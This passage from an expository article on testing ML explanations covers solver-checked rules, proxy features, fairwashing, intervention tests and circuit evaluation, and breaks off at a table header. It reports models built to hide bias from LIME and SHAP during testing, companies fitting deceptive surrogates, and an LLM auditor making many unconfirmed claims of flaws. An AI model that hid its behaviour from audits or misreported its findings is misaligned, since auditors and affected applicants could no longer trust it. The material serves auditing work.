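| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

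The last two columns explain much of the variation. On the online loan data, a proved rule needed only 1.4 conditions on average, so the model's decisions must often have depended on a single feature, and a short rule could capture them completely. On the German credit data, a proved rule needed nine, but Anchors gave about two. Some explanations had no counterexamples but were longer than necessary, because they included conditions that the solver could remove. This was true of 20.6% of LIME's rules on the COMPAS data and at most 1.7% of Anchors' rules on any data set.

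Checking a rule took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the data, and repairing one took 0.1 to 8.3 seconds. Finding the shortest proved rule took longer than finding a minimal one. For German credit, it took about a minute and reduced the average rule length from 9.0 conditions to 6.3.

These results are for boosted trees and do not transfer directly to neural networks, whose constraints are much harder to solve. They also treat any counterexample as a failure, but Anchors usually targets a precision of 95%, so its rules can have many. Marques-Silva (2023) replies in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that such rules mislead people by leaving out features that are critical to the decision. The pit viper rule supports this, since it has no condition on feathers or a backbone. But a rule would count as broken in the table above whether it failed for one input in a million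 or for half of all inputs.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

A solver, like a generator of nearby inputs, can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 15 years in the same job. If only such applicants break a rule, a lender could reasonably argue that the rule is good enough for real people.

The tester can rule out impossible inputs by adding constraints to the search. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give the example of a constraint that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. They acknowledge that a user may not know all the constraints that apply. When the solver returns an impossible input, the tester can add a constraint that excludes it and run the solver again. This works for tables with a few dozen features but not for photographs, because nobody can write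 down the constraints that separate a possible photograph from random dots.

The other approach is to count how many possible inputs break the rule. This gives the rule's precision when every possible input is weighted equally. *Hard to Explain* (2024) similarly counts how many changes to chosen features alter the output, excluding changes that produce an input outside the permitted set.

The pit viper rule fixes only two of the seven features that the model uses, milk and fins. The other five can each be yes or no, which gives 32 combinations. The model's answer is "reptile" for three of them, so the rule's precision is 9%. Many of the 32 are absurd, such as a feathered animal with six legs. If the tester adds the constraints that feathered animals have a backbone and six-legged animals do not, 16 combinations remain, including the toad and the chicken, and the precision rises to 19%.

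A real model has far too many possible inputs to list. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used a program that estimates how many solutions a set of constraints has without finding them all. They applied it to small neural networks with about 25 neurons per layer, in which the weights and the values passed between blocks of layers could only be −1 or 1. Such networks are easy to write as logical constraints, but the constraints for the census network still had 50,000 variables.

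Anchors generated rules for 300 random cases from each of three data sets and reported an average precision of about 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the precision found by counting, first over all inputs that meet the rule's condition, then over only those that also share at least half of their remaining features with the original case.

| Data | Average difference, all inputs | Average difference, inputs near the case |
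|---|---|---|
| Online loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Census incomes | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The reported figures were already close to 1, so nearly all of the difference must come from lower counts. A typical rule for the census network therefore held for roughly two thirds of the inputs it covered. The rules did better near the original case but were still well short of 0.99.

Part of the gap may come from evaluating the rule on different distributions. Anchors fills in the missing features with values from real records, so common values appear often, while the count gives a rare job the same weight as a common one. A rule could have a precision of 0.99 for the people in the data and 0.65 for all combinations of their features, and both figures would be correct. The first figure better describes the lender's current applicants, and the second indicates that the rule could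 become less precise if the applicants change.

### Rules that contradict each other

A tester can sometimes prove that a rule is wrong without using the network. If two rules give different outputs and some input meets both conditions, at least one rule must be wrong for that input, because the network gives it only one output. To find such pairs, Siala and colleagues give a solver the conditions of both rules and the constraints on possible inputs. If there is a solution, the rules contradict each other.

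They used Anchors to generate rules for every case in the validation sets of the three data sets in the last table, using four kinds of model. They found contradictory pairs of rules for every combination of data and model. For the neural networks, 0.5% of the pairs of rules with different outputs were contradictory on the reoffending data, 1.1% on the loan data and 3.6% on the census data. On the census data, that amounted to 3,212 contradictory pairs among only 597 rules. The shares were highest for logistic regression, at 8% to 9%.

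The constraints in this experiment only kept each feature's values consistent, so that a length of 17 could not also be above 30. They did not link different features, so some of the contradictions may involve people who could not exist. A tester can check a particular pair by looking for a stored record that meets both conditions.

People can use this test when they have the explanations but cannot query the network. Suppose a refused applicant receives the reason "two or more missed payments" and an approved applicant receives "income above 60,000". A person with two missed payments and an income above 60,000 would meet both conditions, so the two reasons cannot both be sufficient for the decisions they explain.

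The four loan rules pass the test because only Rules 2 and 3 have overlapping conditions, and both predict refusal. But the predictions of rules that are consistent with each other can still differ from the network's decisions, as Rule 3's often do.

Unordered rule sets are more prone to contradictions. Siala and colleagues also examined rules that two software packages had learned directly from data. On average, about half of the pairs of rules with different outputs were contradictory for one package and 99% for the other, which combines many weak rules by design. A reader who sees only one of the rules that apply to a case may not know that others support the opposite output.

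### The size of network that solvers can handle

Neural networks are harder for solvers than boosted trees. Most of them use ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and the network becomes a linear formula only once every unit's state is fixed. A loan network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units has 2^48 possible on-off patterns, or about 280 trillion. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that checking a single set of features is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Building a minimal rule takes one such check for every feature.

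The leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds show that the output cannot change anywhere in the region, the proof is finished. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter bounds for each. A typical rule's condition also defines a region of inputs, so the same tools can test the rule.

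An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools the following year. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2026 problems include some on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, but a network's inclusion does not mean the tools could solve every problem about it.

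Many of the competition's problems involve checking whether small changes to one input can alter the output. Checking a rule is often harder, because a rule such as "income of at least 40,000 and no missed payments" leaves every other feature free to take any value, and the bounds get looser as the region it covers gets larger. Studies that build minimal rules have therefore used much smaller networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested two exact methods on handwritten digits, using networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 neurons. It measured how the time grew with image size on a network with only two such layers, so that fewer runs would hit the time limit.

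Approximate methods can handle larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike in the region of interest and tracks the error this introduces, so the solver works on a smaller network. Boumazouza and colleagues use bounds alone to decide which features can be dropped together. They add up the most that dropping each feature could narrow the gap between a rival class and the predicted one. In the animal example, amphibian starts 0.0837 behind reptile for the pit viper. Dropping the tail could close the gap by 0.0626 and dropping venom by 0.0735. Each amount is smaller than the gap but their sum is larger, so either feature can be dropped, but not both.

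For a neural network, the bounds overestimate these effects, so the resulting rule may include unnecessary conditions, but it has no counterexamples in the region considered. The method worked on a ResNet, a fairly deep image network, classifying small colour photographs. Exact methods were too slow for this network. The guarantee covers only a fixed neighbourhood of the original image, not every image with the same values in the chosen pixels.

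A loan network with 48 hidden units is within the range of the exact methods, so a lender could reasonably expect a solver to prove or disprove some of its rules. If the solver returns a counterexample, the tester should run it through the actual network, because the solver and the deployed software can round numbers differently. The 2026 competition accepts a counterexample only if the input meets the stated conditions exactly. If the resulting output misses the required values by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

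### Extracting rules that match exactly

A rule set with no counterexamples can be extracted from a small network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this using the network's weights. The method requires every feature to be a category, so numbers such as age must be sorted into a few bands. It finds which combinations of categories turn each hidden unit on or off, then combines these conditions layer by layer until it has listed every combination that gives a positive output, with all others giving a negative one.

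Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units, which both output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato. The network outputs "ripe" when their sum is at least 1, so the complete rules are "if red and medium, then ripe", "if red and big, then ripe" and, by default, "not ripe".

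Real data produces much longer lists. Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of only six and three neurons on four data sets. For each network, they also made a shortened list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data | Rules, complete list | Rules, shortened list | Fidelity, shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong, shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
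| Census incomes | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The complete lists have a fidelity of 100% by construction. But one of them has 12,802 rules, too many for anyone to read, even though its network had only nine hidden neurons. The shortened lists are easier to use but not exact. On two of the data sets, they are least faithful on the cases the network gets wrong, which are the cases an auditor is most likely to examine. On the nursery data, the network was wrong in only 1.2% of test cases, but these cases account for more than a third of the disagreements between the network and the shortened list.

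The complete list makes counterexamples to the shortened one easy to find. Any input that meets one of the deleted rules and none of the remaining ones gets a positive output from the network and a negative one from the shortened list. An analyst who publishes the shortened list could keep the complete one and check each explanation against it before sending it out.

### Using counterexamples to improve the rules

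A search for counterexamples can also be part of the extraction. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) do this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each. They extract an automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states, instead of if-then rules. Each symbol moves the automaton from one state to another, and the final state determines whether it accepts or rejects the sequence.

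The extraction uses a learning algorithm called L*, which works in a loop:

1. It asks the network to classify chosen sequences.
2. It builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
3. It asks for a sequence on which the automaton and the network disagree.
4. It uses that counterexample to refine the automaton and starts again.

The third step is the difficult one. Weiss and colleagues keep a second, rough model of the network, made by grouping similar internal states, and compare it with the automaton. When the two classify a sequence differently, the researchers run it through the network. If the automaton was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough model was wrong, they split one of its groups and continue. Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it.

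They compared this search with random sampling on networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. Very few random sequences contain properly nested brackets, so a simple automaton that rejects nearly everything looks accurate on a random sample. Each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. With a limit of 400 seconds, the guided search produced an automaton for one of the networks that reached eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences. The automaton from random sampling reached two levels and agreed on 87.12%. The guided search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training examples.

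In another test, a network trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. The method found three strings with no @ sign that the network accepted, taking a few seconds per search. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

But the method could not produce a useful automaton for the email network. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than guessing on the training examples, and then it ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. They also note that the search can end too early, because the automaton and the rough model may agree while both differ from the network.

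## Testing whether a rule names the features the network uses

A rule can give the same output as the network on every real application and still name the wrong feature. This happens when two features are closely correlated and the network uses one while the rule uses the other, which is called a proxy feature. Comparing outputs on ordinary data can't reveal the mistake, because the two features rise and fall together. To detect it, the tester has to change one feature while holding the other fixed.

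### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove with a two-feature example that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule this out. The first feature, x₁, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The second, x₂, always equals x₁. The two models are

network: output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

rule: output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Because x₁ = x₂ for every input in the evaluation distribution, the rule's outputs always match the network's, and global fidelity is 100%. Consistency is also 100%, as is agreement among any applicant's real neighbours. But the rule leaves out the only feature the network uses. Given an input with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the network would output 1 and the rule would output 0, but the data contains no such input.

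A difference that never appears in the data still matters when someone acts on the explanation, because a person who changes only x₁ will get the same output as before. It also matters if the correlation weakens in a new population, or if the law allows a lender to use x₁ but not x₂.

Exact equality is rare, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for less perfect correlations. Suppose a network uses race and somebody wants to explain it with rules that don't mention race. Rules with high fidelity exist if the other features contain enough information to reconstruct race, and if a readable rule set can exploit that information. Three quantities have to be small:

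- d, the disagreement between the network and the best readable rules of any kind
- r, the disagreement between the network and the best substitute model that doesn't use race
- a, the fidelity lost when readable rules for that substitute must also avoid race.

The rules without race then disagree with the network on at most a fraction d + 2r + a of inputs. If d and r are each 1% and a is 0.5%, fidelity is at least 96.5%. The r counts twice because the proof goes from the network to the substitute and back.

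Models can also reach the same output through different features without anyone intending it. In an example from *ReasonX*, two models predict that a person has a high income, but the rule for one relies on age and the rule for the other on education. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, finds that models with matching predictions don't necessarily rely on the same parts of the input.

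### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether explanations of this kind mislead people. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

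The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, with if-then rules that used race and gender and neither of the features the students wanted. It was 83% accurate. As explanations, they fitted three more rule sets to its outputs, choosing which features each could contain. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

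| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The differences in fidelity are far too small to account for the differences in trust. Trust depended on whether the students saw race and gender in the rules, and the reasons they wrote down are consistent with this. The researchers had warned all of them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning seems to have made little difference.

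The groups had only about ten students each, so the 9.1% and the 10% probably each represent one student. With ten students, a result of 70% has a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%, so we can't tell from this study whether Explanation 3 was more persuasive than Explanation 1. The evidence is much stronger that trust differed between rules with and without race and gender. Roughly two students in 21 trusted the model after seeing those features, compared with about 15 in 20 who didn't see them.

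The other six students could explore the model with an interactive tool and ask, for instance, how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that letting people ask about a feature missing from an explanation can undo some of the harm.

### An explanation that names race by mistake

A proxy feature can also make a model look more biased than it is. Rudin points out that most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so the explanation that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black could match the model's outputs fairly well but misdescribe how it computes them.

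Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear model can't fit a nonlinear effect of age. Since race is correlated with age, the race term may have picked up what the model missed. Because the company keeps COMPAS secret, Rudin concludes only that it may not depend on race beyond such correlations. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That would also be an honest label for extracted rules whose only evidence is a fidelity score.

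Research on discrimination uses the word "proxy" differently. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model's computation that is associated with a protected attribute, such as race, and influences the output. A network that never receives race as an input could use postcodes in this way. Changing a person's race would not affect its outputs, but this would not make it fair.

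### Fairwashing

A company can also choose proxy features on purpose, to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easy it is. The algorithm looks for rule lists with a low value of

cost = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs, and β sets how much it counts. LaundryML produces many such lists, and the company picks the most convenient.

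For a model predicting high incomes, the difference between men and women was 13 percentage points. For the chosen rule list, which agreed with the model 90.8% of the time, the difference was 5.8 points. A tool that ranks features by importance ranked gender second for the model and last for the rules. On data about reoffending, the difference between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the rules, but the rules agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which might make an auditor suspicious.

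Fidelity is a poor defence because changing a small share of outputs can narrow the gap. Narrowing it from 13 points to 5.8 requires changing one group's rate by 7.2 points. If women are about a third of the people, changing the output for 7.2% of them affects 2.4% of everyone, so fidelity could in principle be as high as 97.6%.

LaundryML also works for single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the researchers looked for a rule list that gave her the same output but treated men and women similar to her alike. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no measured unfairness for every woman. Each explanation would pass a check that runs the woman's case through both models and compares the outputs.

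In a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted surrogates with less than half the unfairness of the original models. Their linear surrogates had fidelity above 92% on incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card defaults. Fidelity was similar for people whose data was not used in the fitting, and even when the surrogates were compared with other models trained on the same task, so a drop in fidelity on new cases is unlikely to reveal the company's fairwashing.

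Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. The gap in the credit card models was only one to four points to begin with, depending on the model and the measure of fairness. A rule that gives everyone the same output has no gap between groups on any of the study's measures, and one such rule, "approve everyone", agrees with the loan network 92.6% of the time. The results for incomes and reoffending are harder to dismiss.

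Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, found a better clue to deceit by comparing a surrogate's fidelity between groups. The differences were significantly larger for surrogates deliberately made to look fair than for honest ones. But Balagopalan's team also found sizeable gaps in honest surrogates, so a gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of deceit.

#### Research since 2025

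More recent results are mostly discouraging for auditors. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that state what would have changed a decision. In its example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, yet it gave the one that changes two features instead of the one that changes only her sex. Even auditors with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations could rarely tell a cherry-picked one from an ordinary one, because honest choices of method and settings already produce so much variety.

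*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score called AXE, which measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's outputs for similar cases. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that AXE always scored the correct explanation above false ones that hid a protected feature. AXE can probably do this only when the false explanation names a feature that predicts the output less well. In the two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ predict the output equally well, so AXE would give an explanation naming x₁ the same score as one naming x₂.

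### The intervention test

Changing only the gender in Alice's application would reveal what the lender left out. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick base their measures of influence on such interventions. For example, an employer's system may hire more men for a job in which both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with hiring. To find out whether gender itself matters for one candidate, the tester changes gender, keeps lifting ability fixed, and checks whether the decision changes.

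A test of an extracted rule needs two kinds of change, one to a feature in the rule's condition and one to a feature that the rule leaves out:

1. Choose cases covered by the rule for which the network and the rule set agree.
2. Change a feature in the rule's condition so that the rule no longer applies, and hold everything else fixed.
3. Run the altered cases through the whole rule set, because another rule may now apply and give the same output as before.
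4. Run the cases whose output should change through the network. The score is the share for which the network's output does change.
5. Go back to the original cases and change a feature that the rules don't use. The rule set predicts no change, so every change in the network's output counts against it.

In the loan example, the network refuses 380 of the 400 applicants whom Rule 2 refuses for having two or more missed payments. The tester sets missed payments to zero for those 380. The rules still predict refusal for 95 of them, because Rule 3 now applies to their low incomes and high debts. The rules predict approval for the other 285. The network approves only 57 of those 285, a score of 20%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 25%.

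The lender would have told the remaining 228 applicants that they were refused because of missed payments, although the network would have refused them even with none. Zero is the most generous value the tester could have chosen. The rule implies that one missed payment is acceptable, but a network that refuses someone with none is unlikely to approve the same person with one.

If the network's probability of approval rises from 0.05 to 0.45, missed payments contributed to the refusal without deciding it. If it stays at 0.05, the network probably does not use them for that applicant.

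An experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) suggests how much this matters to borrowers. The researchers trained a linear classifier on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict defaults, and ranked the features behind each applicant's score with two versions of SHAP. One version preserves the correlations in the data, and the other breaks them, as an intervention does. The researchers then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the second ranking, because the first credited features that were correlated with the ones the model used but had little or no effect on its output.

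The first version even assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't have it as an input. Rules fitted to real data can make the same mistake, because the fitting procedure detects only that a feature is correlated with the output. Chen and colleagues still see a use for the first version. When they simulated which genes affect the response to a cancer drug, it recovered more of the true genes than the second did. It suits people who want to use a model to learn about the world, but a refused applicant needs an explanation of the model itself.

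Changing an unused feature is similar to a test used for written explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses this existing test, which inserts a word into a language model's input. If the model's answer changes but its new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

### Redundant causes and interactions

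A score of 20% shows that the network doesn't treat Rule 2's applicants as the rule implies, but there are several possible causes. Suppose the network also receives the number of days each applicant was overdrawn in the past year, which is closely correlated with missed payments. The network may be using days overdrawn, with missed payments serving only as a proxy in the rule. Or either problem may be enough for a refusal, so an applicant is still refused when only one is removed. To distinguish these explanations, the tester sets each feature to zero separately and then both together. The table shows two possible results for the 285 applicants.

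| Change | Approved, if missed payments are mostly a proxy | Approved, if either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments to zero | 57 | 57 |
| Days overdrawn to zero | 228 | 40 |
| Both to zero | 285 | 285 |
| Share of credit for missed payments | 20% | 53% |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that SHAP also relies on. It averages the effect of a feature over every order in which the tester could make the changes. In the right-hand column, changing missed payments first adds 57 approvals, and changing them second adds 285 − 40, or 245. The average is 151, which is 53% of 285. In the left-hand column, the effect is 57 in either order. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so with many features a tester would have to sample orders at random.

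If either problem alone is enough for a refusal, missed payments do count against these applicants, as Rule 2 states. The rule is still bad advice, because most of them would have to fix both problems to get a loan and the rule includes only one.

Redundancy can also affect the extraction itself. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analyses how Anchors explains decisions about text, and proves that if the method tries every possible rule, it never includes a word that the classifier ignores. Anchors tests a rule by deleting each of the other words independently half the time, which breaks the correlations that proxies depend on. But it can leave out a word that the classifier uses if the word occurs often enough. Suppose a classifier approves of a review only if it contains both "cheap" and "good", and one review has "cheap" once and "good" five times. The chance that all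 five copies of "good" are deleted is 1 in 32, so the rule "contains cheap" has a precision of 96.9%. This exceeds the usual target of 95%, so Anchors leaves "good" out of the explanation.

Interactions between features cause the opposite problem. If the network refuses people only when they have both missed payments and many days overdrawn, removing either one leads to approval. Rule 2 would then get a perfect score on missed payments while omitting half of the reason, and only changing days overdrawn, which the rule doesn't use, would reveal the omission. A few changes that have no effect for one applicant don't show that the network doesn't use a feature, because that is true only if changing the feature never alters the output, whatever the values of all the other features.

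### Features that cannot change alone

Some features are tied together by definition. If the application form also asks for the date of the last missed payment, an applicant with no missed payments can't have such a date. The tester has to change both fields together, and the result applies to the pair. Altered inputs must also be possible in the other ways that tests near a decision require.

Correlated features can make the score harder to interpret. Setting missed payments to zero for someone who was overdrawn for 200 days creates an applicant who could exist but may resemble nobody in the network's training data. If so, the network's output is an extrapolation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses artificial data with a known formula to argue that a related technique, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values, gives misleading results when the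 model is flexible and the features are correlated. Part of the 20% score could likewise come from the network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar combinations of features.

The best check is to look for real applicants with no missed payments and many days overdrawn. If the network refuses most of them too, the result doesn't depend on invented applicants. If the lender's files contain none, this is like the two-feature example. The test can still show which feature the network's formula uses, but that matters in practice only if such people ever apply.

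### Automated and dishonest testing

An intervention test needs only queries, so software can run it on many features. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, audit models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models. In eight, the flaw made a known risk factor lower the predicted risk instead of raising it. GPT-6 Astra chose its own inputs, saw only the predictions, and audited each model three times.

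It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three failures all concerned the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds to look for. (The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra what kinds of problem to report.)

Of the automated tester's 113 checkable reports that a feature worked in the wrong direction, 91 failed because the feature's average effect was in the expected direction. In 29 of these, the reported effect held for at least 5% of patients, as can happen when features interact. Liu and Yang could not find the effect in the model for the other 62. An automated tester can therefore suggest which features to change, but a program should repeat each intervention on a stated set of cases before anyone relies on the result.

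These tests assume that the network behaves normally while being tested. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model made biased decisions on real data but hid the bias from LIME and SHAP. This was possible because many of the artificial inputs those methods generate are unlike real ones. A dishonest lender could hide bias from intervention tests in the same way, which is another reason to include real applicants who differ in the feature of interest.

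The lender could also replace the network after the test. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a company can add without changing any decision the auditor has seen. If two groups of 5,000 people have equal approval rates and the auditor checks 1,000 decisions, the company can, in the worst case, open a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. This assumes the company can change any other decision, and the gaps were smaller in experiments with real classifiers. Larger audits left less room for manipulation but did not eliminate it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes audits that withstand sophisticated manipulation as an unsolved problem.

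## Testing explanations taken from inside language models

Researchers who study language models often try to describe the parts inside the model that produce a behaviour, as well as how its outputs depend on its inputs. These explanations can fail in the same two ways as a loan rule. They can give a different output from the model (an output failure) or the same output for the wrong reasons (a failure of reason).

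### How attention heads move information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a row of numbers for each position. Each layer in turn adds to these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention heads carry information between positions, while components called MLPs transform the information at each position separately.

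An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each row. To update position t, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the query at t by the key at t and at every earlier position, which gives each position a score.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result into row t.

With q for queries and k for keys, the weight on position i is

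weight = e^(q_t · k_i) / (sum over all positions j up to t of e^(q_t · k_j))

Because the weights add up to 1, a word that attracts attention takes it away from the others.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn this calculation into rules. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each row of numbers from a few items in a long list of features. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "If". The output of each attention head has its own list of features, and the rules predict when one of those output features is active. There are three types:

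- A skip-gram rule looks for two things in order, with any text between them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule describes an exception. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

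The method finds skip-gram rules by giving each pair of input features two scores. One measures how strongly the later feature makes the head attend to the earlier one, and the other how much the earlier feature then raises the output feature. With 24,576 input features there are about 600 million pairs, so the method narrows them to 10,000 candidates before ranking them. It predicts that the output feature is active if the text contains any pair on the final list.

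The experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and 100 features from each head. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had a worse fit, which Friedman and colleagues think could be due to limits in the underlying lists of features. Even at 100 rules per feature, the full set would be hard to read, because each head has 2,048 output features and the whole model would need about 29 million rules.

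The test set may also make the fit look better than it is. For each feature, it consists of held-out passages from two groups, the 100 with the strongest activations and 100 random ones with zero activation (an appendix gives 150 of each). It leaves out weaker activations. The random passages are also easy cases, because few resemble the text that activates the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall, the share of active cases the rules catch, over precision.

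The equal split between active and inactive test cases also affects precision. Suppose a list of rules catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly marks 5% of the inactive ones as active. Its precision is 95% when half of the test cases are active, but only 15% in ordinary text if the feature is active at 1% of positions.

The test can miss absence rules, for example. One feature in the first layer responds to "://" followed by "com", at the end of a web address. If the address also contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The skip-gram rule still predicts that the feature will be active, so a Twitter address is a counterexample and an output failure. But such an address is unlikely to be among the strongest activations and seldom appears in random passages.

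Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding a distracting word to the start of passages that matched a skip-gram rule. The average activation fell further with each added copy, up to four. They found possible distractors for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for most features overall. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, so these exceptions are too common to ignore.

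### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right next word is "Sara". Researchers who studied GPT-2 small by hand identified a circuit for this task consisting of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name. Inhibition heads use this information to steer another group, the name movers, away from copying that name.

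To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a prompt but replace the activity of everything outside the circuit, which is known as ablation. The parts they keep compute as usual, and the replacement values can come from several places:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses averages over other prompts.
- Resampling uses the values from one other prompt, such as a sentence with three different names.
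- Optimal ablation uses constants that the researchers train to keep the output close to the full model's.

The usual score, faithfulness, has the form

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the average margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one, and "empty" means that everything has been replaced. A circuit with the same average margin as the model scores 1. But two averages can be equal even if the circuit and the model give different answers to many individual prompts.

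### Agreement on a model's errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits' answers directly with the model's, separating prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On the name task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how often four circuits chose the same name as the model under mean ablation. Three came from automated methods: ACDC removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on-off switch for each connection. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong.

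| Circuit | Size | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong | Agreement, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
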